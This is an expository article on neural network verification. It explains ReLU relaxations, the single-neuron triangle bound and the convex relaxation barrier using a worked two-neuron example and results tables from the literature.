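# The convex relaxation barrier in neural network verification, and relaxing several neurons jointly

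## Verifying a ReLU network by over-approximation

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network has a stated property for every input in a given set. The set usually contains infinitely many inputs, so testing cannot prove the property. Image classifiers that score well on ordinary pictures often mislabel one, with high confidence, after a change to its pixels that a person would hardly notice. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. Networks are also used to control machines, and *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved several properties of 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, for instance that the advice is always "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

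Fast verifiers usually replace the network with an over-approximation, which allows everything the network can do and some things it cannot, and compute a bound for that instead. If the bound is good enough to prove the property, the property also holds for the real network. If it is not, the property may still be true, because the failure may come entirely from the extra behaviour.

### The network and the question

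A feedforward ReLU network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a vector x from the previous layer, computes weighted sums z = Wx + v, and applies ReLU(z) = max(0, z) to each sum. Training sets the weights W and constants v, which then stay fixed. A neuron is one weighted sum together with its ReLU. It is on when the sum is positive, and outputs the sum unchanged; it is off when the sum is negative, and outputs 0. The final layer usually omits the ReLU.

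The following network is small enough to solve by hand. It is adapted from an example in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification* (Singh, Ganvir and colleagues, 2019).

- Inputs: x₁ and x₂, each anywhere in [−1, 1]
- Weighted sums: a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂
- ReLUs: p = ReLU(a) and q = ReLU(b)
- Output: f = p + 2q

*Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) uses a general definition of network verification, which is deciding whether every input in a set X leads to an output in a set Y. When the network f has one output and Y is the set of numbers at most t, this becomes the optimization problem of finding the maximum of f over X and comparing it with t. Here the property to prove is f ≤ 4 on the whole input square.

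The standard case in the literature is the robustness of an image classifier, which computes a score f_j(x) for each class j and outputs the class with the highest score. Let x₀ be an image that the network labels correctly as class c, and let ε be a small number. The L-infinity ball of radius ε around x₀ is the box of all images in which no pixel differs from x₀ by more than ε. The network is robust at x₀ if the margin f_c(x) − f_j(x) is positive for every x in the ball and every wrong class j. A verifier therefore minimizes one margin per wrong class, which means nine minimizations for handwritten digits. Minimizing a margin is equivalent to maximizing its negative.

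A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property true, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every case exactly. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. Under the rules of the field's annual competition, given in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, a tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing for running out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer.

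"Exactly" here means in real arithmetic. Computers run networks in floating point, and Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the numerical details of execution can affect whether an input extremely close to the boundary of a property counts as a counterexample.

### Attacks: bounds from below

Before trying to prove that f ≤ t, it makes sense to look for an input that breaks it. The usual tool is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. It starts at a random point of the ball and repeats one step, which *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) writes out as

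x_new = Π( x + α · sign(∇J(x)) ).

Here J is the quantity to increase, ∇J is its gradient, α is a step size, and Π is the projection that moves a point outside the ball to the nearest point in it. Each pixel therefore moves up or down by α, in whichever direction raises J.

Every point that PGD visits is an actual input, so the value of f there is a lower bound on the true maximum. A single point where f exceeds t refutes the property, but failing to find one does not prove it, as the example network shows. The two diagonals divide its input square into four triangles, and f is linear in each. PGD on f reaches the corner (1, −1), where f = 4, if it starts in the right or bottom triangle. If it starts in the top triangle, it stops at (1, 1), where f = 2, under the common convention that ReLU has slope 0 at 0. In the left triangle both neurons are off and the gradient is zero, so PGD never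 moves. Random restarts solve this problem in two dimensions, but an image has hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) compared PGD, a strong attack, with exact answers on classifiers of handwritten digits. For one network at ε = 0.1, PGD found failures on 4.11% of test images, and the exact figure was 4.38%. For a network of the same architecture, trained for larger perturbations and tested at ε = 0.4, PGD found failures on 39.22% of images against a true 48.98%, missing about a fifth of them.

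### Exact answers and what they cost

Once someone decides which neurons are on and which are off, nothing nonlinear remains. The output is a linear function of the input, and the decisions themselves are linear inequalities (a ≥ 0 if the first neuron is on, a ≤ 0 if it is off). Maximizing a linear function under linear inequalities is a linear program, or LP, which computers solve in polynomial time. The example has two neurons and so four LPs:

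| First neuron | Second neuron | f becomes | Maximum | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | a + 2b = 3x₁ − x₂ | 4 | (1, −1) |
| on | off | a = x₁ + x₂ | 2 | (1, 1) |
| off | on | 2b = 2x₁ − 2x₂ | 4 | (1, −1) |
| off | off | 0 | 0 | anywhere in the case |

The true maximum is 4, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, so the property f ≤ 4 holds with nothing to spare. (The point lies on the border between two cases, because a = 0 there.)

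With n neurons the table has 2ⁿ rows. The aircraft networks have 300 ReLUs each, which makes about 2 × 10⁹⁰ rows. Mixed-integer programming packs the table into a single problem and leaves it to a solver to skip as many rows as possible. Tjeng and colleagues give each ReLU a switch s that may only be 0 or 1. For a weighted input z that always lies between l and u, and an output y, they require

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u·s,  y ≤ z − l(1 − s).

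When s = 0, the first and third inequalities force y = 0, and the second then gives z ≤ 0, so the neuron is off. When s = 1, the second and fourth force y = z, and the first then gives z ≥ 0, so the neuron is on. The encoding is therefore exact. Letting s take any value between 0 and 1 gives the triangle relaxation, the tightest convex bound on a single ReLU.

The numbers l and u are the neuron's pre-activation bounds. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is on for every input in the set, and if u ≤ 0, it is off for every input, so the solver needs no switch in either case. It needs one only for an unstable neuron, whose bounds have opposite signs. Tjeng and colleagues timed their verifier on two networks that had the same architecture, with 4,804 ReLUs each, but were trained differently. The first had an average of 121 unstable neurons per image and took 3.5 seconds; the second had 546 and took 136 seconds.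 On the first network, the verifier could also rule out more of the wrong classes early, so the count of unstable neurons doesn't explain the whole difference, but it predicts the time much better than the total number of ReLUs does.

A cleverer algorithm almost certainly can't avoid the case analysis in general, because exact verification is NP-hard. A polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP, and few computer scientists believe that such methods exist. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) gives a short proof of hardness using Max-Cut, the NP-hard problem of dividing a graph's vertices into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. For any graph, build a network with one hidden layer that has an input xᵢ in [0, 1] for each vertex i and two neurons, ReLU(xᵢ − xⱼ) and ReLU(xⱼ − xᵢ), for each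 edge between i and j. The two neurons add up to |xᵢ − xⱼ|, and the network's output is the sum over all edges. This sum is convex in each input separately, so an input can be moved to at least one of 0 and 1 without lowering the output. The output therefore reaches its maximum at a point where every input is 0 or 1. At such a point it equals the number of edges between vertices at 0 and vertices at 1, so its maximum is the solution to Max-Cut.

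Katz and colleagues gave the first proof that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. They started from 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a logical formula whose clauses have three terms, and used a small subnetwork meant to force each input close to 0 or 1. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) showed that this subnetwork lets every value between 0 and 1 through. They fixed it and added a missing bound on how many digits a counterexample may need, so the result still holds.

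Restricting the problem does little to make exact verification easier. Froese and colleagues proved that it is hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output over any input set with an interior, whatever the set's shape. Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) proved in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* that it is also hard for deep networks with a single input in [0, 1] and four neurons per layer. The problem is easy with one neuron per layer, and widths two and three remain open. The hard cases also do not depend on finely tuned weights. Under a standard assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, Soltanalian proved that adding random noise to every weight does not make exact verification efficient on average for all starting networks.

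All of these are worst-case results, so we can infer little from them about the networks that people actually train. Sälzer and Lange also note that exact verification takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a constant. The exponential growth comes from the number of on/off combinations of the ReLUs.

### Bounds from above

A relaxation avoids those choices by giving up exactness. The combinations of inputs, neuron values and outputs that the network can produce form a set that is not convex, meaning that a straight line between two of its points may leave it. A convex relaxation replaces this set with a larger convex set that contains it, and maximizes f over the larger set. The result is at least as high as the true maximum, so a verifier that proves f ≤ t this way is sound. It is not complete, because the relaxed maximum may exceed t even when the true maximum does not.

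The best choice for the larger set is the convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains the original. A linear function has the same maximum over a set as over its convex hull, so using the hull of the whole network's behaviour would give an exact answer. But computing that hull is at least as hard as the original problem. Practical relaxations instead take hulls of small pieces, often one neuron at a time, and combine them, which introduces the slack.

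Interval arithmetic, the crudest relaxation, bounds each quantity in the example separately. Both a and b lie in [−2, 2], so p and q lie in [0, 2], and f ≤ 2 + 2·2 = 6. The intervals for a, b, p and q are as narrow as possible, yet the bound on f is 50% above the true maximum of 4. To reach 6, a and b would both have to equal 2. But a = 2 only at (1, 1), where b = 0, and b = 2 only at (1, −1), where a = 0. Interval arithmetic cannot prove f ≤ 4 because it ignores that a and b are computed from the same two inputs.

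Bound propagation keeps part of that information. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) describes it as a greedy way of solving the relaxed problem. Each ReLU gets one straight line above it and one below it, valid between its pre-activation bounds. To bound f from above, the method writes f in terms of the last hidden layer, replaces each neuron by its upper line where its coefficient is positive and by its lower line where it is negative, and collects terms. This gives a linear function of the previous layer, and the method repeats the substitution until only the inputs remain. It can then maximise the function over the input box without solving an LP, by setting each input to its upper limit if its coefficient is positive and its lower limit if it is negative. Substitution is tighter than interval arithmetic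 when terms cancel. When both neurons of the example are on, f = a + 2b, and intervals for a and b still give 6, while substitution gives 3x₁ − x₂ and the correct maximum of 4. Speed matters because the two pre-activation bounds for each neuron are themselves answers to bounding problems, and Salman and colleagues point out that a practical network may require solving millions of these problems.

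Branch-and-bound turns these incomplete bounds into a complete method. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, presented it as a general scheme and showed that several earlier verifiers are special cases. The algorithm first bounds the whole problem. If that bound is too loose to prove the property, the algorithm splits the problem in two, either by halving the input set or by fixing an unstable neuron on in one half and off in the other, and bounds each part again. It discards any part where the bound proves the property, and stops if it finds a counterexample. In the example, the starting bound of 6 is too loose, so the algorithm splits on b. When b ≤ 0, q = 0 and f = p ≤ 2, which settles that half. When b ≥ 0, the interval bound is still 6, so the algorithm splits again on a. One part then has f = 2b ≤ 4, and the other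 has f = 3x₁ − x₂ ≤ 4. This takes three cases instead of the table's four. A tight enough starting bound would have made splitting unnecessary, and in a network with hundreds of unstable neurons, discarding a part early can eliminate an astronomical number of cases. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, runs bound propagation on graphics processors inside branch-and-bound, and also uses the mixed-integer encoding on smaller networks.

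## The triangle: the tightest convex bound on one ReLU

The interval bound of 6 on the example network ignores every link between the network's quantities. The link that takes the least computation to restore is between a neuron's weighted sum z and its output y = ReLU(z). The triangle relaxation restores it with three linear inequalities, which define the smallest convex set containing all the pairs (z, y) that the neuron can produce. Most fast verifiers use the triangle or a weaker version of it.

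### The three inequalities

Only an unstable neuron, with pre-activation bounds l < 0 < u, needs a relaxation. Its graph consists of a flat segment from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and a rising segment from (0, 0) to (u, u). The graph is not a convex set because the line segment from (l, 0) to (u, u) runs above it.

Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, enclosed the graph with the inequalities

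y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The lower bounds y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z hold because y is the larger of 0 and z. The upper bound is the line through the graph's two end points, since its right-hand side is 0 at z = l and u at z = u. This line never drops below the ReLU. When z ≤ 0, the output is 0 and the right-hand side is at least 0, because z ≥ l. When z > 0, the output is z, and the inequality z ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l) simplifies to −lz ≤ −lu, which is true because −l is positive and z ≤ u. The region is therefore a triangle with vertices (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u).

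### Why no convex set is smaller

All three corners of the triangle lie on the graph. A convex set that contains three points also contains the triangle between them, so every convex set that contains the graph contains this triangle. The triangle is itself convex and contains the graph, so it is the graph's convex hull.

The proof can also be written out with explicit weights. Take any z and y, and give the corners these weights:

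- (u, u) gets y/u
- (l, 0) gets (y − z)/(−l)
- (0, 0) gets the remainder, 1 − y/u − (y − z)/(−l)

The weights add up to 1, and the weighted sum of the corners is always (z, y). This sum is an average only if no weight is negative. The weight of (u, u) is non-negative exactly when y ≥ 0, and that of (l, 0) exactly when y ≥ z. Multiplying the weight of (0, 0) by −lu and rearranging shows that it is non-negative exactly when y(u − l) ≤ u(z − l), which is the upper bound. The three inequalities therefore hold exactly when (z, y) is an average of points on the graph.

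With l = −2 and u = 2, for example, the triangle contains the point (0, 1), although a ReLU outputs 0 when its weighted sum is 0. Any convex bound must include this point because it is halfway between (−2, 0), where the neuron is off, and (2, 2), where it is on.

Relaxing the mixed-integer encoding so that its switch s can take any value between 0 and 1 gives the same triangle. The condition y ≤ u·s requires s ≥ y/u, and y ≤ z − l(1 − s) requires s ≤ (z − l − y)/(−l). Given y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z, a suitable s exists exactly when y/u ≤ (z − l − y)/(−l), which rearranges to the triangle's upper bound, y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

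Salman and colleagues state that, for any activation function bounded on the interval, the convex hull of its graph lies between the greatest convex function that never exceeds the activation function and the smallest concave function that never falls below it. ReLU is already convex, so the lower boundary of its hull is the ReLU itself, and all the error is on the upper side.

### The size of the error

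The triangle has a base of length −l and a height of u, so its area is −lu/2. The vertical distance between the upper line and the ReLU grows from 0 at z = l to its greatest value at z = 0, then shrinks back to 0 at z = u. At z = 0 it is

−lu/(u − l),

which is always less than both −l and u. A neuron that is only just unstable therefore costs little. Between −2 and 2 the area is 2 and the greatest error is 1. Between −0.1 and 3.9, a range of the same width, the area is 0.195 and the greatest error is below 0.1. Halving both bounds halves the greatest error and quarters the area.

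Any valid l and u give a valid triangle, but looser bounds give a larger one, so the quality of the relaxation depends heavily on how the bounds are computed. Computing them exactly for a neuron deep in a network is as hard as verification. Ehlers computed initial bounds with interval arithmetic from the known range of the inputs (pixel values, for instance, lie between 0 and 1), then tightened them with LPs.

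### Keeping one lower line

The triangle's two lower lines cause trouble for bound propagation. A lower bound on f = p + 2q could use p ≥ 0 or p ≥ a, and q ≥ 0 or q ≥ b, which gives four possible linear bounds: 0, a, 2b and a + 2b. These are the four rows of the example's case table, so keeping both lines brings back the enumeration that the relaxation was supposed to avoid. Singh, Gehr and colleagues point out in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (2019) that with k unstable neurons in the sum, there can be 2ᵏ functions to substitute back through the earlier layers. The fast methods therefore keep the upper line and replace the two lower lines with one, y ≥ αz, for some α between 0 and 1.

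They differ in the choice of α. Fast-Lin, from *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), uses α = u/(u − l), which makes the lower line parallel to the upper one and turns the triangle into a parallelogram. The verifier DeepZ uses the same shape. *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues) proves that this slope gives the smallest area of any parallelogram with two vertical sides that encloses the graph. That area is −lu, twice the triangle's. The parallelogram's height is −lu/(u − l) at every z, while the triangle reaches that height only at z = 0. *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* (Tang, 2022) uses this height to bound how far such a method's estimate of a neuron's range can be from the true range.

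CROWN and DeepPoly choose whichever of α = 0 and α = 1 gives the smaller area. The area is u(u − l)/2 for α = 0 and −l(u − l)/2 for α = 1. For a neuron whose input lies between −1 and 3, the triangle has area 1.5, the parallelogram 3, the shape with α = 1 has 2, and the shape with α = 0 has 6. The choice affects results noticeably. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) compared CROWN with Fast-Lin on a seven-layer classifier of small colour photographs. The average L-infinity radius within which they could prove robustness against a randomly chosen wrong class rose from 0.00134 with Fast-Lin to 0.00169 with CROWN, a gain of 26%.

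Area is only a rule of thumb because the best lower bound depends on how the rest of the network uses the neuron. Suppose the same neuron, with input z between −1 and 3, feeds an output of −y that we want to bound from above. Minimizing the area selects y ≥ z, which gives −y ≤ −z ≤ 1. The bound y ≥ 0 leaves three times the area but gives −y ≤ 0, which is exact. The full triangle includes both lower bounds, so an LP over triangles doesn't require choosing between them.

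### What "tightest" means for a whole layer

In the plane of one neuron's input and output, the triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU's graph between l and u. Salman and colleagues warn that they use "optimal" only in this local sense, not to mean the best convex relaxation of the network.

A layer of n ReLUs has n weighted sums and n outputs, so its graph lies in 2n dimensions. Salman and colleagues prove that the convex hull of this graph is the product of the n triangles, provided that the weighted sums range over a box, meaning that each zᵢ can take any value between lᵢ and uᵢ whatever the others are. A point then belongs to the hull exactly when each pair (zᵢ, yᵢ) lies in its own triangle.

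The reason is easiest to see with two neurons. Over a box, any point on one neuron's graph can occur together with any point on the other's. Let P be a point in the first triangle, an average of graph points Pᵢ with weights wᵢ, and let Q be a point in the second, an average of graph points Qⱼ with weights vⱼ. Then (P, Q) is the average of the pairs (Pᵢ, Qⱼ) with weights wᵢvⱼ. Each of those pairs can occur, so (P, Q) is in the hull. The same argument works for any layer in which no two outputs share an input, which Salman and colleagues call "non-interactive". Max-pooling, which outputs the largest value in each window of a layer, violates this condition when the windows overlap.

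So when the inputs to a layer fill a box, relaxing its neurons jointly gains nothing over relaxing them one at a time. Joint relaxation can help only when the inputs don't fill a box, which is usually the case because the weighted sums in a layer all depend on the same earlier values. In the example, a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂ each range over [−2, 2], but together they satisfy |a| + |b| ≤ 2, which is a diamond with half the area of the box.

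When a verifier uses triangles, its LP still contains the equations for a and b, which restrict them to the diamond and exclude the impossible corner a = b = 2 that produced the interval bound of 6. But the upper lines have to stay above each ReLU over the whole box. The LP therefore takes the hull over the box and then cuts it down to the diamond, and the result is larger than the hull over the diamond itself. Salman and colleagues list this among the possible sources of looseness in every method of this type.

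### The bound of 5

For the example network, l = −2 and u = 2 for both neurons, so the upper lines are p ≤ 1 + a/2 and q ≤ 1 + b/2. Substituting them into the output gives

f = p + 2q ≤ 3 + a/2 + b = 3 + (3/2)x₁ − (1/2)x₂ ≤ 5.

The last step sets x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1. The true maximum is 4, so the triangles remove half of the interval bound's excess.

The remaining looseness comes from the triangles themselves, not from the simple substitution. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, the weighted sums are a = 0 and b = 2, and the upper lines allow p = 1 and q = 2. These values also satisfy all the lower inequalities, so the point is in the relaxed set and the maximum of an LP over the full triangles is exactly 5. Singh and colleagues, whose paper on joint relaxation is the source of this example, also found that solving the LP did not improve on DeepPoly's bound of 5.

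At this relaxed point, everything is correct except p, which is 1 instead of ReLU(0) = 0. This error is the largest the triangle allows, −lu/(u − l) = 1. The point (a, p) = (0, 1) is halfway between (−2, 0) and (2, 2), so it mixes a case where a = −2 with one where a = 2. Neither case can occur with b = 2, which requires the input (1, −1) and therefore a = 0. The first triangle allows the mixture because it doesn't involve b. The inequality 2p + 2q − a − b ≤ 2, which involves both neurons, excludes the point and lowers the bound to 4. The convex hull of the first ReLU together with the weighted sum that feeds it does the same.

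Changing the first layer's weights confirms that the dependence between a and b causes the gap. Suppose a = 2x₁ and b = 2x₂, and the rest of the network is unchanged. Both sums still range over [−2, 2], so the triangles are the same, but (a, b) can now be any point in the box [−2, 2]². The relaxed bound is 3 + x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 6, and the network reaches 6 at (1, 1).

In the original network, the pre-activation bounds cannot be tightened over the whole input square, because −2 and 2 are the exact limits of a and b. Ehlers's tightening procedure finds narrower bounds by considering only possible counterexamples. It adds the negation of the property, here f ≥ 4, to the LP and then minimizes and maximizes each neuron's value again. The first round narrows a to [−2/3, 2] and b to [0, 2]. The second neuron is now always on, so it needs no relaxation, and the bound on f falls from 5 to 4.5. Another round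 lowers it to 4.125, and each further round divides the excess over 4 by four. A few rounds would prove f ≤ 4.01, but no finite number of rounds proves f ≤ 4. Each round requires two LPs per neuron.

In a deeper network, the error in one layer enlarges the triangles in the next. Suppose a third neuron in the example has the weighted sum f − 4. Its true range is [−4, 0], so the neuron is always off and outputs 0. With the upper bound of 5 on f, the range becomes [−4, 1]. A verifier then has to treat the neuron as unstable, and its output is 1 at the relaxed point where f = 5. In *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification*, Roth (2021) warns that such errors may grow from layer to layer, because each layer's pre-activation bounds depend on those of the layers before it.

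## The barrier: what was proved and what was measured

Solving the LP over the triangles exactly did not lower the bound of 5 on the example network, so the looseness there comes from the triangles themselves. For trained networks in 2019, the cause was less clear. The fast verifiers of the time kept one lower line per ReLU instead of two, used substitution instead of an LP solver, and computed their pre-activation bounds with the same shortcuts. If these shortcuts caused most of the looseness, better algorithms for the same relaxation would remove most of it.

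Salman and colleagues proved that no verifier in a large family can do better than the best single-neuron relaxation, a limit they named the convex relaxation barrier. They then computed this limit on trained networks, which took more than 22 years of processor time. On most of the networks, it was only modestly better than the results of faster approximations.

### The relaxed problem and its premises

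Let xₖ be the vector that enters layer k, zₖ its weighted sums, and σ the activation function, here ReLU. Bounding an output exactly means maximizing a linear function of the last layer's output under four constraints:

- x₀ lies in the input set
- zₖ = Wₖxₖ + vₖ
- lₖ ≤ zₖ ≤ uₖ
- xₖ₊₁ = σ(zₖ)

(The paper minimizes, because it bounds a margin from below. Only the signs change.) The fourth constraint is the one that makes the problem hard. The relaxed problem replaces it with

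σ_low(zₖ) ≤ xₖ₊₁ ≤ σ_up(zₖ),

where σ_low is a convex function that never exceeds σ between the pre-activation bounds, and σ_up is a concave function that never falls below it. The equations for the weighted sums stay exact.

The framework assumes a convex input set, such as the L-infinity ball, and a feedforward network, which may include convolutions and skip connections. The pre-activation bounds are given in advance, and each layer's relaxation must hold over the whole box they define, so the framework does not cover relaxations over anything smaller. Salman and colleagues call the relaxation with the tightest possible σ_low and σ_up the "optimal layer-wise convex relaxation". For ReLUs, it gives each neuron its own triangle, so it is a single-neuron relaxation.

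### Why a dual method does no better

Several verifiers use a Lagrangian dual instead of solving the relaxed problem directly. The dual moves equations from the constraints into the objective, each multiplied by a number called a multiplier. Any choice of multipliers gives a valid bound, because the real network satisfies the equations, which makes the added terms zero. A dual verifier can therefore stop at any time and still return a valid bound, while an LP solver working on the relaxed maximization itself has to finish first.

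One could take the dual of either of two problems, the first of which is the relaxed problem. Salman and colleagues prove (Theorem 4.1) that the best multipliers then give exactly the relaxed maximum, a property called strong duality, as long as the slopes of σ_low and σ_up stay bounded. For ReLU this is a textbook fact about linear programs. The theorem is needed for curved activation functions such as the sigmoid. Strong duality for these is usually proved with Slater's condition, which requires a point that satisfies every inequality strictly, and such a point may not exist. For example, if a weighted sum is always −1 but the verifier only knows that it lies between −1 and 1, the upper and lower functions meet at −1, the only value that can occur, so no point lies strictly between them there. The proof avoids the condition by shifting all the constraints slightly and showing that the maximum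 changes at most in proportion to the shift.

Taking the dual of the relaxed problem therefore does not tighten the bound. Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, instead took the dual of the exact problem, which keeps the real activation functions rather than replacing them with triangles. Theorem 4.2 shows that if no two outputs in a layer share an input, the best bound from this dual equals the best bound from the dual of the best relaxation.

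The example network shows why. Multiply the equations for a and b by μ₁ and μ₂ and add them to the output:

D(μ₁, μ₂) = max [ ReLU(a) + 2ReLU(b) + μ₁(x₁ + x₂ − a) + μ₂(x₁ − x₂ − b) ].

The maximum is over all a and b in [−2, 2] and all x₁ and x₂ in [−1, 1], with nothing tying a and b to the inputs except the two added terms. It therefore splits into three separate maximizations:

- ReLU(a) − μ₁a is greatest at an end of the interval, where it is 2 − 2μ₁ or 2μ₁. The larger of the two is at least 1.
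- 2ReLU(b) − μ₂b is likewise greatest at an end, and its maximum is at least 4 − 2μ₂.
- The terms in x₁ and x₂ have the maximum |μ₁ + μ₂| + |μ₁ − μ₂|, which is at least 2μ₂.

These add up to at least 1 + 4 = 5 for any choice of multipliers. Setting μ₁ = 1/2 and μ₂ = 1 gives 1 + 2 + 2 = 5, so the best bound is 5, the same as with the triangles.

After the split, the first ReLU affects the dual only through the maximum of a linear function of (a, ReLU(a)) over the ReLU's graph. That maximum is the same over the graph's convex hull, which is the triangle, so replacing the ReLU with its triangle does not change the dual. At μ₁ = 1/2, the points on the graph at a = −2 and a = 2 tie for the maximum. Their midpoint is (0, 1), the impossible pair that produced the LP's bound of 5.

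Salman and colleagues prove the general case with the Fenchel–Moreau theorem, which states the same fact for functions and their convex envelopes. Dvijotham and colleagues had already proved the ReLU case by showing that their dual is equivalent to the dual of Ehlers's LP. The general case also includes step functions, sigmoids, polynomials and max-pooling with disjoint windows, among others. A later dual, in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021), divides the network differently and needs fewer multipliers, but its optimum for ReLU networks is the same.

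### Which verifiers the limit covers

Together, the theorems imply that three quantities are equal: the maximum of the best relaxation, the best bound from its dual, and the best bound from the dual of the exact problem. A verifier that uses looser functions than the triangle's, or suboptimal multipliers, cannot get a tighter bound. This limit applies to interval arithmetic. It also applies to Fast-Lin, DeepZ, CROWN and DeepPoly, because each replaces the triangle with two lines and then substitutes backwards.

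A dual algorithm that Eric Wong and Zico Kolter published in 2018 also falls under it. The algorithm sets all its multipliers in one backward pass through the network. This pass gives the same bounds as Fast-Lin when the lower line is parallel to the upper one, and the same bounds as CROWN when the lower line is chosen as in CROWN. Researchers derived these methods from quite different starting points, but they all approximately solve the same problem.

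The comparison requires the methods to use the same pre-activation bounds, as Li, Xie and Li (2020) state in their survey of the field, *SoK*. An LP over triangles built from loose bounds can give weaker results than bound propagation with tight ones. Finding the true limit requires computing the pre-activation bounds with LPs too.

Even then, the limit applies only to bounds that hold over the whole input set, not to every use of triangles. Ehlers's tightening procedure uses only triangles but gets a bound below 5 on the example, because it considers only possible counterexamples.

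The framework does not cover exact verifiers, branch-and-bound, methods that bound how fast the output can change with the input, or semidefinite relaxations, which also constrain products of neurons' values. *(DNN)^2* (Zhang, Papalia and colleagues, 2026) used a recent semidefinite relaxation and matched the exact answer in about 95% of tests on small networks.

### The measurements

Salman and colleagues compared three algorithms. LP-ALL computes the limit. It works forward through the layers, bounding each neuron's pre-activation by solving LPs over the triangle relaxations of all earlier layers, and then solves one more LP for each wrong class. LP-GREEDY gets all its bounds from Wong and Kolter's backward pass, without an LP solver. LP-LAST takes its pre-activation bounds from the backward pass and solves LPs exactly for the final margins.

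LP-ALL was never meant as a practical verifier. The paper roughly estimates that ten images on a network of 10,000 neurons require 100,000 LPs, which would take one machine about 11 days at ten seconds each. The researchers spread the experiments' around 100 million jobs over 1,000 processor nodes.

The first experiment bounded the robust error of classifiers of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Robust error is the share of test images for which some image within ε gets a wrong label, including images the network already mislabels. The share of images that are successfully attacked gives a lower bound, and the share that a verifier fails to prove robust gives an upper bound. The mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues provides both bounds, which are equal if it finishes within its time limit, here 3,600 seconds.

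In the network names below, MLP-A means one hidden layer of 500 neurons, and MLP-B means two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. NOR means ordinary training, ADV means training on adversarial examples found by PGD, and LPD means training to make Wong and Kolter's bound tight.

| Network | ε | PGD (lower bound) | Mixed-integer range | LP-GREEDY (upper bound) | LP-ALL (upper bound) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
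| ADV-MLP-B | 0.03 | 4.17% | 4.18–5.78% | 13.40% | 10.04% |
| ADV-MLP-B | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 71.34% | 61.59% |
| ADV-MLP-A | 0.1 | 11.51% | 14.36–30.81% | 67.50% | 60.14% |
| NOR-MLP-B | 0.02 | 10.06% | 10.16–13.48% | 35.11% | 26.41% |
| NOR-MLP-B | 0.05 | 53.37% | 53.37–94.04% | 99.39% | 97.95% |
| LPD-MLP-B | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% (exact) | 18.32% | 17.24% |
| LPD-MLP-B | 0.3 | 57.29% | 59.85% (exact) | 66.85% | 60.17% |

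On ADV-MLP-B at ε = 0.1, the backward pass proves 28.66% of the images robust. Replacing it with exact LPs everywhere (LP-ALL) raises this to 38.41%, but takes an enormous amount of computation. The mixed-integer verifier proves at least 65.63%. The backward pass's shortcuts therefore lose about 10 percentage points, and the triangle relaxation loses at least another 27. On the LPD networks, however, LP-ALL is always within 3 percentage points of the exact answer.

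The second experiment looked for the minimum adversarial distortion, the radius of the largest L-infinity ball around an image that contains no adversarial example. A search with PGD bounds this radius from above, and a search with each verifier bounds it from below. This time the networks were larger and included convolutional ones, and the images came from MNIST and from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. The following averages, in thousandths, are for MNIST:

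| Network | Training | LP-GREEDY | LP-LAST | LP-ALL | PGD | PGD ÷ LP-ALL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two convolutional layers | NOR | 14.98 | 16.29 | 18.87 | 52.70 | 2.8 |
| Two convolutional layers | ADV | 73.42 | 77.09 | 85.94 | 155.16 | 1.8 |
| Two convolutional layers | LPD | 153.17 | 160.83 | 160.83 | 226.72 | 1.4 |
| Four convolutional layers | NOR | 6.12 | 6.42 | 8.76 | 43.32 | 4.9 |
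| Nine hidden layers of 500 | ADV | 20.77 | 21.99 | 28.50 | 129.45 | 4.5 |

Across all the NOR and ADV networks on MNIST, PGD's radius was 1.5 to 5 times the largest that LP-ALL could prove. For CIFAR-10 the paper gives a factor of 1.5 to 2, although the averages in its results range from about 1.4 to 2.4. Untrained networks with random weights showed similar gaps, with factors between about 1.9 and 4.5. The gap therefore occurs even without training, though training may be able to shrink it.

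### How far the evidence reaches

The distortion figures are the weaker half of the evidence. They rest on ten images per dataset, so the factor for any single network is uncertain. The searches for LP-LAST and LP-ALL were also coarse, stopping at a precision of 5% of LP-GREEDY's radius. In the LPD row above, 160.83 is exactly 5% more than 153.17, so the table doesn't show how much those two methods really gained there. But a 5% step is too small to explain a factor of 2.

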